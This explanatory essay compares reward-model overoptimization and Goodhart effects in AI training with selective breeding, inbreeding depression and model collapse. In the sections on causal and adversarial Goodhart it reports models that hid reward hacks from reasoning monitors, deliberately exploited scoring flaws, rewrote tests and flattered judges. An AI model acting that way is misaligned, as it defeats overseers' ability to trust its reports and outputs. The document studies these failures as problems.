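A crude example shows why. Suppose a scorer has the same normal errors as before, but also mistakenly gives its maximum score to one output in 1,000, whatever its quality, and the developer breaks ties at random. Such a mistake seldom appears in ten draws, but at least one almost always appears in 10,000, and the developer then ends up with an output of average quality. The table gives the target gain, in standard deviations, for this scorer, for the bent relation and for normal errors alone.

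| Outputs drawn | Normal errors only | Relation bends | One mistaken top score in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 2.31 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

If the proxy's errors are independent of quality, selecting harder can at worst return quality to its starting average, because a good output is always at least as likely to be selected as a bad one. Best-of-n does worse than a random draw only if the outputs that the proxy overrates most are worse than average.

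*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors in reinforcement learning. Developers often penalize KL divergence from the starting policy in the hope that staying close to it will keep the new policy from going far wrong. Kwa and colleagues prove that this works if the errors are light-tailed, with the best policy becoming arbitrarily useful as the penalty loosens. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

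For example, suppose an output's error exceeds t with probability 1/t², so one output in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy that gives one of those outputs once in every thousand answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by more than 1,000. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.02 nats. If rewards were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

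Kwa and colleagues also searched for the outputs that real reward models score highest and found scores consistent with light-tailed errors. That counts against heavy tails as the usual cause of overoptimization. But the researchers warn that heavy-tailed distributions are common elsewhere, so future sources of reward could have them.

Heavy-tailed errors come from noise, as in regressional Goodhart, but they can do the kind of damage people associate with extremal Goodhart. The nearest equivalent in breeding would be a clerk adding a zero to an animal's recorded weight. The animal would rank first whatever its genes, but breeders would soon notice the mistake because its offspring would have ordinary weights.

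### Indicators and causes

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the target but does not cause it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that changing one may then not affect the other. Growth and egg number, discussed earlier, are a breeding example. Fast-growing hens laid slightly more eggs, but a breeder who selected them for that reason would get fewer eggs in the next generation.

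Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem than training is. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, and the reward model has learned to favour length. Best-of-n picks long answers from those the language model already writes, and many of these are long because they are informative. Training can teach the language model to write at length without adding information, which weakens the correlation between length and informativeness.

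Rewriting a prompt can cause the same failure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that revised its own prompts to score higher with an automated judge. One revision raised the share of explanations that the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favored. The system became no more precise at identifying defects, which was its job.

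Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. This check became less reliable during a training run at Google, which the company analysed to estimate the effect of letting the reward depend on the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, wording related to hacking the reward became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that Google associates with such hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

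If hacks also increased by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. Someone who tracked only how often the model mentioned hacks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. At the start, the reasoning was a useful indicator because the model mentioned nearly nine hacks in ten. Once the reward depended on the reasoning, mentioning a hack could lower the model's reward, and the model could avoid this by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

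The run was small and did not contribute to a production model. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the process that set the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that training on the reasoning caused the earlier fall in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the training caused the rise in hacking, which may have had other causes.

### Errors that a policy can find

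Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a person or a policy exploits the proxy. A rare flaw in a reward model may never matter under best-of-n, but training can make outputs that exploit it common. If one output in a million exploits the flaw, a set of 1,000 draws will include one only about once in 1,000 attempts.

The tilted policy, which multiplies each output's probability by an exponential of its reward, shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose ordinary rewards are normally distributed, and one output in a million exploits the flaw and earns a reward ten standard deviations above the average. At an optimization strength (β) of 1, exploits make up 1.3% of outputs. At 1.5 they make up 51%, and at 2 they make up over 98%.

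Real training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it, but it may get there gradually. If slightly flattering answers score slightly higher, the model writes more of them, and some of the new ones will be more flattering still. Wang and colleagues describe a progression in what models exploit:

- surface features, such as length and flattery
- checks on the final answer alone, which a model can satisfy with made-up reasoning
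- the biases of the model or person doing the judging
- the test environment itself, for instance by rewriting the tests

Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to include adversarial Goodhart, because their models were not powerful enough. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that were. Anthropic's experiment with programming tasks has since produced a model that deliberately exploited flaws in its scoring. Breeding has no close counterpart, since animals do not look for ways to raise their own scores.

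### How researchers measured the downturn

Measuring overoptimization with people would require a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its score, which they called the "gold" score, as the true target. In each pair of outputs, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these comparisons.

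They optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each of these proxies, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as they went. It rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gold score, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

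Here α determines the early gains and β the later losses (this β is unrelated to the strength of optimization in the tilted policy). Under the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Because KL divergence grows so slowly with n, the return can take vastly more draws than the peak. If the peak came at about 150 draws, the curve would return to zero at about 24 million.

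The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 draws and then tested it with 60,000. It predicted the results well, which is better evidence than a close fit to data they had already seen.

A bent relation would produce a parabola. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, so a target that follows a curve such as 0.6x − 0.15x² would rise and fall as a parabola in d. Gao and colleagues also attribute the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart, and the gap between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart, which reduces the gain without reversing it.

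Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all of them, while β fell smoothly as size increased. A small drop in β can have a large effect. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gold score from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 nats to about 20.

More data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and so gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

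These experiments could not measure how far human judgements differ from what people want, because the gold model was the target by definition. Both kinds of reward model also used the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have shared errors that would not show up as a difference between their scores.

### Measurements since 2022

Developers now often train policies directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimize. With GPT-4 as the judge, the curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence. A parabola in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence about what causes the fall.

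In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the original design with newer models and asked how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 outputs for each of 128 new prompts.

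Their theory treats outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the target cannot gain more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of the compared outputs that could answer a given prompt. The K in this formula is the limit on gain from optimization. The other term is a limit on knowledge, and it works like selection intensity. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, so the most that anyone could learn from them is which of those outputs is best. A breeder who has measured 2M animals faces the same limit.

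The limit rises very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. In the experiments, a line fitted to this square root explained 97 to 99% of the variation in each proxy's highest gold score when labels were noise-free, and about 95 to 96% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

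This theory explains why gains run out but not why the target falls. The proof that a policy can come close to the limit uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate of the target given the data, and its predictions are correct on average however hard the policy optimizes. Real reward models have no such guarantee. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that developers let KL divergence grow only as fast as log(pM), since going further risks overoptimization and stopping earlier leaves information unused.

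Overoptimization does not always follow the same course. Wahi cites work from 2025 by Khalaf and colleagues on methods that select among outputs, in which the target could rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Wahi's paper, from September 2026, includes an exact example with five invented outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy score |
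|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy scores the three common outputs almost correctly and the two rare ones far too high. A single random draw has an average true reward of 0.31. Best-of-8 usually returns output b, c or d, and its average is 0.68, the highest for any number of draws. With 100 draws the average is 0.29, lower than with no selection, and with 1,000 it is 0.10, because the developer nearly always gets output e. The average proxy score rises throughout, from 0.30 to almost 1.

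With a second proxy, which greatly overrates the common output a, best-of-2 lowers the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. Even this mild selection does harm, so a developer could not avoid the loss by stopping early. These numbers illustrate possible behaviour and do not describe any real reward model, but they show that it matters which outputs a proxy misjudges, as well as by how much.

### Lost variation or a faulty proxy?

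Best-of-n never changes the model, so it separates the two possible causes of a downturn. In Wahi's example, the model still produces all five outputs with their original probabilities, and a developer who noticed the problem could go back to eight draws and recover the 0.68. The starting policy was also unchanged when best-of-n lowered the gold score for Gao and colleagues, so proxy error alone can make the target decline.

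Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so the two are hard to compare by that measure. At equal proxy scores, they looked similar. Reinforcement learning gave a lower gold score at first but reached a higher peak. Because reinforcement learning reduces variety, its peak should have been lower if lost variety had caused much of the damage. This suggests that the damage came mainly from the proxy, though the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not measure variety in these runs.

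Losing variation makes the proxy's errors matter more. If scores have a correlation of 0.6 with quality, 36% of their variance reflects real differences in quality and 64% is error. If training removes three quarters of the variance due to quality and leaves the error variance unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.35. Once all the outputs are equally good, every remaining difference in score is an error. Breeders' predictions also become less accurate when selection uses up the variation they capture well, but a policy can also produce new errors as it changes.

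Lost variation also makes the damage harder to undo. A developer who used best-of-n can correct the reward model and select again from the same outputs, but after reinforcement learning, the outputs that a corrected reward model would prefer may have become too rare to sample. Yue and colleagues found that making a trained model's choices more random did not bring back all the answers it had lost, so the developer might have to return to an earlier version of the model.

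## Is there an equivalent of inbreeding depression in AI?

A policy that loses variety may lack outputs its developer needs later, but a flock that does so can suffer sooner, because inbreeding makes the animals less healthy and fertile. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite a newspaper report that described training a model on machine-written text as computer science's version of inbreeding. Whether the comparison is accurate depends on how inbreeding causes harm.

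### Hidden harmful alleles

Many harmful alleles are rare and at least partly recessive, so a single copy does little harm. Suppose 1% of the alleles at a locus are harmful. If unrelated animals mate, only one calf in 10,000 gets two harmful copies. An animal's inbreeding coefficient, F, is the chance that its two copies descend from the same ancestral copy. The share of animals with two harmful copies is

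q² + F × q(1 − q)

where q is the frequency of the harmful allele. For the young of a brother and sister, F is 25%, and the share rises to about one in 390.

Doekes, Bijma and Windig (2021), in *How Depressing Is Inbreeding?*, give the expected change in a trait's average across all loci:

change = −F × Σ 2pqd

Here p and q are the frequencies of the two alleles at a locus, and d is how far an animal with one copy of each exceeds the midpoint between animals with two copies of one and animals with two copies of the other. If two copies of the harmful allele lower the trait by 10 points and one copy has no effect, d is 5. At an F of 25%, the locus in the example lowers the average by 0.025 points, but a thousand such loci would lower it by 25. If the effects of alleles simply add up, d is zero and inbreeding does not change the average.

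Inbreeding alone does not change the allele frequencies p and q on average. It does harm by pairing matching alleles in the same animal, so a herd can become less healthy before it loses any alleles.

Overdominance is a rival explanation. At an overdominant locus, animals with two different alleles are healthier than animals with two copies of either, so inbreeding does harm even though neither allele is defective. The formula fits both explanations. Inbreeding exposes harmful recessive alleles and selection can then remove them, which geneticists call purging, but selection cannot purge an overdominant locus in this way.

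### Fast and slow inbreeding

Latter and Robertson (1962), in *The effects of inbreeding and artificial selection on reproductive fitness*, measured the damage in fruit flies from a laboratory population of about 5,000. They put 25 pairs of test flies in a bottle with 25 pairs from a standard stock, then divided the number of offspring from the test flies by the number from the standard flies. This competitive index reflects males' mating success, females' egg-laying and larval survival.

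They mated brothers with sisters in some lines, and kept others going with ten randomly chosen pairs per generation:

| Mating | Generations | Expected inbreeding coefficient | Competitive index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original population | – | 0% | 3.93 |
| Brother with sister | 1 | 25% | 1.88 |
| Brother with sister | 4 | 59% | 0.80 |
| Brother with sister | 10 | 89% | 0.23 |
| Ten random pairs | 10 | 36% | 3.14 |
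| Ten random pairs | 25 | 62% | 2.39 |

At an inbreeding coefficient of about 60%, flies inbred slowly were three times as fit as flies inbred quickly. The figures for brother-sister mating count extinct lines as zero. Purging could explain the difference, because slow inbreeding gives natural selection more time to remove harmful alleles. Latter and Robertson point out that overdominance could also explain it, if natural selection kept favouring flies with two different alleles and so preserved more variation than expected. But one line was still half as fit as the original population after ten generations of brother-sister mating. Latter and Robertson calculated that if overdominant loci were at all common, having two different alleles could be only 1 to 2% better on average than having two copies of the better one.

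Frankham, Smith and Briscoe tested purging more directly in *Effects on heterozygosity and reproductive fitness of inbreeding with and without selection*. They mated siblings for seven generations in 40 lines of flies and selected for reproductive fitness in half of them. All 20 selected lines survived, compared with 15 of the 20 unselected lines. The inbred lines were still less fit than the outbred flies they came from, so purging does not make inbreeding safe.

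### Damage from inbreeding and damage from selection

The lines with ten random pairs let Latter and Robertson separate the damage done by inbreeding from the damage done by selecting for a trait. From the same population, they selected lines for more or fewer bristles, or for longer or shorter wings, and also gave each line ten pairs of parents per generation. There were two lines for each direction of selection:

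| Selected trait | Generation | Index, unselected lines | Index, lines selected upwards | Index, lines selected downwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bristles on the side of the thorax | 25 | 2.39 | 2.00 and 2.21 | 1.17 and 1.02 |
| Bristles on the abdomen | 20 | 2.37 | 1.36 and 1.86 | 0.28 and 0 (sterile) |
| Wing length | 10 | 3.14 | 1.43 and 1.87 | 0.39 and 0.28 |

In the lines selected for more bristles on the thorax, inbreeding accounted for most of the damage. The index fell from 3.93 to 2.39 without selection, and the further drop to about 2.1 with selection was not statistically significant. In the short-winged lines, most of the damage came with selection. In three of the twelve selected lines, Latter and Robertson attributed the whole decline to inbreeding.

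The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of selection, because selection also speeds up inbreeding, by an estimated 10 to 20% in these lines. The two causes can also combine. In one line selected for fewer abdominal bristles, about 38% of the copies of one chromosome carried an allele that killed any fly with two copies. A single copy seems to have reduced the number of bristles, so selecting for fewer bristles had spread the allele.

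### How much inbreeding costs farm animals

Doekes and colleagues combined 154 studies of cattle, pigs, chickens, sheep, goats, horses and rabbits. The median loss for each percentage point of inbreeding was 0.13% of a trait's average, or 0.59% of its standard deviation. Leroy's 2014 analysis of 57 studies had found mean losses of 0.14% and 0.56%. At the median rate, the offspring of half-siblings, with an F of 12.5%, would be about 1.6% worse than outbred animals in a typical trait.

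The true figure may be lower, because small studies reported large harmful effects more often than large beneficial ones, which suggests that some researchers did not publish unwelcome or inconclusive results. Relative to their averages, reproduction and survival lost about as much as production traits such as milk yield, although they are commonly expected to suffer more. But the effect differs between traits within a breed. *Exploring inbreeding depression in Brazilian Angus cattle population* reports significant losses in growth but no significant effect on the number of ticks.

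The flies lost about 2.7% of their competitive index per point of inbreeding under brother-sister mating, roughly 20 times the livestock figure. The loss is larger partly because the index combines several traits, and small losses in each multiply. Latter and Robertson cite a poultry study with a similarly broad measure, the number of chicks per hen that survived to nine months. That number fell by about half at an inbreeding coefficient of 25%.

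Genomic selection can make inbreeding accumulate faster because it shortens generations and makes selection more accurate. Misztal and colleagues reported a figure of 1.4% per generation for Holstein cattle over the decade to 2021, but their wording is unclear about whether this is the rate of inbreeding or the increase in that rate. If it is the rate, four generations would lower a typical trait by about 3% of a standard deviation. The flock in the earlier example gained 56% of a standard deviation in one generation, so a trait under direct selection can easily keep improving despite inbreeding, but traits that nobody selects have no such gain to offset the decline.

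Genomic selection does not always speed up inbreeding. Wageningen University & Research's *Impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity in 5 local cattle breeds* (2026) describes a study of breeds from the Netherlands, Norway and France. After breeders introduced genomic selection, the rate of inbreeding rose in Meuse Rhine Yssel and Tarentaise cattle but fell in Norwegian Red, Abondance and Vosgienne. The changes did not always coincide with the introduction of genomic selection. The researchers think much of the difference comes from how breeders manage each population, including which animals they mate.

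### Hybrid vigour

If two inbred lines have fixed harmful alleles at different loci, their offspring inherit a good copy from one parent or the other at each of these loci, and can be much more vigorous than either parent. This is called hybrid vigour, or heterosis. *Are responses to artificial selection for reproductive fitness characters consistently asymmetrical* treats it, together with inbreeding depression, as substantial evidence that alleles that improve fitness tend to be dominant.

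Vigour in maize can depend closely on having two different alleles of a gene. Latter and Robertson describe an experiment in which Sentz and colleagues crossed inbred lines, then crossed the hybrids back to their parents, producing plants with different levels of heterozygosity. Yield dropped markedly as heterozygosity fell from 100% to 75%, changed little between 75% and 25%, and dropped markedly again between 25% and zero. A backcross reduces yield by pairing up alleles the hybrid already had, so a plant can lose vigour without the breeder losing any good alleles.

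Roberts's crosses between large mice helped mainly by adding new variation for selection to work on. Hybrid vigour, by contrast, appears in the first generation, before any further selection. It fades if the hybrids breed among themselves, because a quarter of their offspring then inherit two copies of the harmful variant at each locus where the parents differed.

### Models trained on their own output

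The usual candidate for inbreeding in AI is training a model on text that an earlier model wrote. Suppose a developer draws n samples from a model, fits a new model to those samples alone, and repeats the process. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that if each model reproduces the frequencies in its sample exactly, the chance that two random outputs differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each round. With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the original variety is left after 100 rounds. A flock with an effective population size of 50 loses heterozygosity through drift at the same rate.

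*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves the same correspondence for a model of word frequencies. A rare word's frequency stays the same on average from one round to the next, but once the word is missing from a sample, later models cannot produce it. A sample of 30,000 words has a 5% chance of missing a word that makes up one in 10,000 words, and a 74% chance of missing one that makes up one in 100,000.

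Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline "model collapse". Rare outputs disappear first, and eventually the model's output barely resembles the original data. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each round fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous round's distribution, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, even though each estimate of the variance is correct on average. After any given number of rounds, the variance has shrunk in most runs but grown enough in a few to keep the average up.

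They also tested a language model with 125 million parameters. Each version's continuations of Wikipedia passages became the training data for the next. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity rose at first, then fell back and levelled off 12.5 to 50% above the first version's. Later versions also wrote text that the first would never have produced. Drift can only remove variants, so the models must also have been adding errors.

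Gilestro found that other trained networks depart from pure drift too. Small sequence-generating networks lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts, because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. A network that drew handwritten digits lost variety faster, going from 30 kinds of digit, counting differences in stroke thickness, to only one after 15 rounds.

### What real data prevents

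Shumailov and colleagues found only minor deterioration when they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested keeping all the data from every round. They trained series of small language models on children's stories, with each model generating as many new stories as the original dataset contained. When the new stories replaced the old ones, errors on test stories rose from round to round. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, errors stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain this difference, since the models still got worse when the researchers replaced the old stories with an equally large set of purely machine-written ones.

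Keeping old data greatly slows the loss of variety. Riis's drift equations imply that if the newest batch makes up a share α of the training data, a round removes a fraction α²/n of the variety, instead of the 1/n removed when all the data is replaced. In a growing collection, the newest batch is half of the data, then a third, then a quarter, so the losses are proportional to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to less than 0.65. With batches of n = 100, the total loss therefore stays below 1% over any number of rounds, whereas replacing all the data each round removes 63% in 100 rounds.

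Fresh human data also helps, just as immigrants restore variation to an isolated animal population. In Gilestro's calculation, a model that receives m real samples per round settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of the variety in the real data, if these samples are a small part of the total. One real sample per round preserves two thirds of the variety, and ten preserve 95%, however much machine-written data the model also receives. Preserving rare knowledge takes far more real samples, because a fact that appears in one real sample in 10,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing among 10,000 of them.

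Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of it, ranging from any increase in error to the loss of all variety. They argue that the catastrophic forecasts mostly rely on the unrealistic assumption that developers throw away their old data each round, but they take the loss of rare data seriously. Xie and Hu (2026) are more worried. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, they write that even a small proportion of machine-written data can cause collapse, that larger models are more prone to it, and that recovery is nearly impossible.

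Some of this disagreement is about definitions. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Gilestro cites a proof that a lasting share of machine-written data can keep a model from matching one trained on human data alone, however large the training set, so a model can stop getting worse and still be permanently worse.

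The source of the machine-written data matters as well as its share. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from each other. In its theory, a model trained only on another model's output need not collapse if that other model learns only from stable sources. The language experiments by Shumailov, Gerstgrasser and their colleagues used models with at most 125 million parameters, so they are better evidence of how collapse happens than of how much a leading model would degrade.

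### Models with common ancestors

Separate models can also be related. Gilestro reports that Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, most of them derived from a few originals, and that in documented cases models generated over 98% of the data used for alignment training. The goblins in GPT-5.5's training data show how a habit can pass from one model to another through generated data.

Shared ancestry can make it easier for one model to pass traits to another. Xie and Hu describe experiments in which a model with a preference for owls generated data that had nothing to do with owls. A second model trained on this data also came to prefer owls, but only if both had started from the same base model. This is evidence that related models can share hidden traits, though it does not measure how similar their everyday answers are.

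Shared faults matter when developers use one model to check another. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, 3.25% do. The formula is the same as for harmful recessive alleles, with q as the rate of misses and F as their correlation. A pair of checkers resembles an animal's pair of alleles because a good checker can make up for a bad one, as a good allele can. But the harm comes from the way developers combine the models, and being related doesn't make either checker worse.

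### One copy instead of two

AI has no established counterpart to inbreeding depression, in which matching gene copies expose faults that were already there. A single model has one set of weights and no second copy to mask a fault. When two skills require different ways of answering the same kind of question, Gilestro writes, "a model, like a chromosome, carries one". His list of correspondences between population genetics and AI includes outbreeding depression, the harm that can follow a cross between very different parents, but not inbreeding depression. Models trained on their own output deteriorate because they lose rare knowledge and accumulate errors, not because matching copies expose existing faults. The term "AI inbreeding" accurately describes the loss of variety, to which the mathematics of drift applies exactly in simple models.

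Merging, in which developers average the weights of separately trained models, can produce an effect that looks like hybrid vigour. Gilestro trained pairs of image classifiers on different classes until each had forgotten the other's classes. Each classifier scored about 50% alone, but the merged model scored 95.5%. It had gained skills from both parents, as Roberts's crossed mice gained alleles from both of theirs. Unlike hybrid maize, it can be copied indefinitely without losing its advantage.

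Gilestro also merged language models repeatedly over six generations, which gives a rough test of whether merging relatives does harm. Models merged every generation with a contemporary from another line ended at 27% accuracy. Models merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached 66%, and models that never merged reached 80%. Merging with the closer relative did less harm, the opposite of what we would expect from inbreeding depression. Gilestro's explanation is that an ancestor answers questions in the same way as its descendant, so averaging the two causes less conflict. The result comes from one small base model and three training runs.

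## Do the breeders' remedies work for reward training?

Breeders can't completely avoid mating relatives or relying on imperfect measurements, so they try to reduce the harm. They limit each family's contribution to slow the loss of variation, and can restore some lost variation with stored semen or a cross with another line. These steps don't make the measurements more accurate, so breeders also measure more traits, score groups of animals or refit their predictions. They can also refuse to breed from animals below a minimum level of fitness. AI developers have counterparts for most of these remedies, but there is little evidence for some of them.

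### Limiting concentration

Animals with high predicted breeding values are often close relatives, so keeping only the top scorers quickly raises inbreeding. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Genomic Mating in Domestic Animals*, trace the standard solution, optimum contribution selection, to work by Meuwissen and colleagues in 1997. The breeder calculates what share of the next generation's genes each candidate should supply. One way to do this is to choose the shares, c, that maximize

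c′g − λc′Ac

Here g lists the candidates' predicted breeding values, so c′g is their offspring's expected average breeding value. A records how closely each pair of candidates is related. Half of c′Ac is the offspring's expected inbreeding coefficient if the parents mate at random, and λ sets how much gain the breeder will give up to reduce inbreeding.

Sánchez-Molano, Pong-Wong and Banos (2016), in *Genomic-Based Optimum Contribution in Conservation and Genetic Improvement Programs*, simulated 20 generations of 1,000 animals each, with a genetic correlation of −0.5 between production and fitness. They compared breeding from the best tenth with optimum contributions that limited inbreeding to 0.5% per generation, and varied the weight of fitness in the selection index. The table shows averages for generations 6 to 20. Genetic changes are per generation, in standard deviations of the measured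 trait.

| Weight on fitness | Choice of parents | Inbreeding per generation | Genetic change in production | Genetic change in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Best tenth | 0.95% | +0.48 | −0.24 |
| None | Inbreeding limited | 0.47% | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| 25% | Best tenth | 0.91% | +0.44 | −0.16 |
| 25% | Inbreeding limited | 0.47% | +0.42 | −0.15 |
| 50% | Best tenth | 0.88% | +0.24 | +0.10 |
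| 50% | Inbreeding limited | 0.46% | +0.23 | +0.09 |

When the index ignored fitness, the limit halved inbreeding and reduced the gain in production by only 4%, or by 10% in the first five generations. It barely changed the genetic decline in fitness, which came from the correlation between production and fitness. It did reduce inbreeding depression, but the researchers had assumed that every ten percentage points of inbreeding lowered fitness by 5%, about four times the median in livestock studies. The simulated predictions were true breeding values plus random error, so the results don't show whether the limit helps when a proxy is systematically wrong.

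Reward training has a similar formula. Wang, Tian and colleagues give the standard objective as the average reward minus a penalty for KL divergence:

E[r] − λ × KL

The breeder's penalty is closer to another measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence. If n candidates are unrelated and not inbred, c′Ac is the sum of their squared shares. For 20 parents used equally, the sum is 0.05. If one parent supplies half of the genes and the other 19 split the rest equally, it is 0.26, about the same as for four equal parents. Multiplying the sum by n and subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence from equal use, so penalizing kinship in such candidates penalizes that divergence.

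Very high scores gain much more probability under a KL penalty than under a chi-squared penalty. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With a chi-squared penalty, the factor is zero below a cutoff and rises linearly with reward above it. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that one output in a million exploits a flaw and scores ten standard deviations above average. If each method raises the average reward of ordinary outputs by two standard deviations, exploits make up over 98% of outputs under the KL penalty and about 0.014% under the chi-squared penalty.

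A strong chi-squared penalty also protects the target. As long as no output's probability reaches zero, the Price equation shows that the target's gain equals the proxy's gain times their starting correlation, with both gains measured in standard deviations. This holds even if the relation between proxy and target is nonlinear or the proxy makes rare, large errors. But the protection covers only mild optimization. If the lowest proxy score is two standard deviations below average, the protection ends once the average proxy score has risen by half a standard deviation.

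Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a weaker guarantee that covers stronger optimization. If the proxy and the target have a correlation of ρ under the starting policy, the target rises by at least

(1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the starting policy and both gains are in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.6 and a proxy gain of 0.5, the guarantee is positive only if χ² is below 0.39.

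To compare the penalties, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and treated a larger reward model's score as the target. The starting model scored 16.37 on the target. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Using a penalty therefore mattered far more than which one they used. Both penalized scores come from the best weight for each penalty, which a developer who cannot observe the target would struggle to find.

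For systems that act over many steps, the penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. In simulated diabetes care, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could choose nearly the same doses as the starting policy at each step and still let blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. Penalties that compared only the doses failed to improve on the starting policy, which scored about −73,000 on the target. Penalties that also compared the patient's condition raised the score to between −49,000 and −48,000, close to the −43,000 achieved by training on the target itself.

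The breeder limits kinship among the current candidates, so the flock's average can still move a long way as long as enough families contribute. The KL penalty instead depends on the distance from a fixed starting policy, so it penalizes improvements as well as harmful changes. It also does not guarantee variety. A policy that always gives the same answer has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats if the starting policy gave that answer a 1% chance.

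Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the KL penalty in their experiments worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the target score at a given distance from the starting policy. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed something similar when they raised the reward for headings and lists. A KL penalty four times as strong roughly halved the eventual increase in formatting but did not slow its initial growth.

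### Measuring more of the target

Dairy breeders responded to falling fertility by adding fertility to their selection indices, in Norway in 1972, Israel in 2000 and the United States in 2003. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* (Weller, Gershoni and Ezra, 2022) examined the results in Israeli Holsteins. The fertility score is 100% for a cow that conceives at the first insemination, 50% for one that needs two, and so on.

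The herd's estimated genetic average for this score fell by about 1.1 points between cows born in 1981 and those born in 2000, then rose by 2.9 points by 2018. Protein yield also kept improving, despite a genetic correlation with fertility of about −0.38. That correlation stayed the same for three decades, although Falconer had argued that selecting for both traits would make it more negative.

The cows' actual fertility nevertheless declined, from 55.6% for those born in 1983 to 46.5% for those born in 2018. If the genetic estimates are right, changes on the farms outweighed the genetic improvement. There was no unselected herd to check this against. Weller and colleagues also point out that natural selection and farmers' preference for fertile bulls favoured fertility too.

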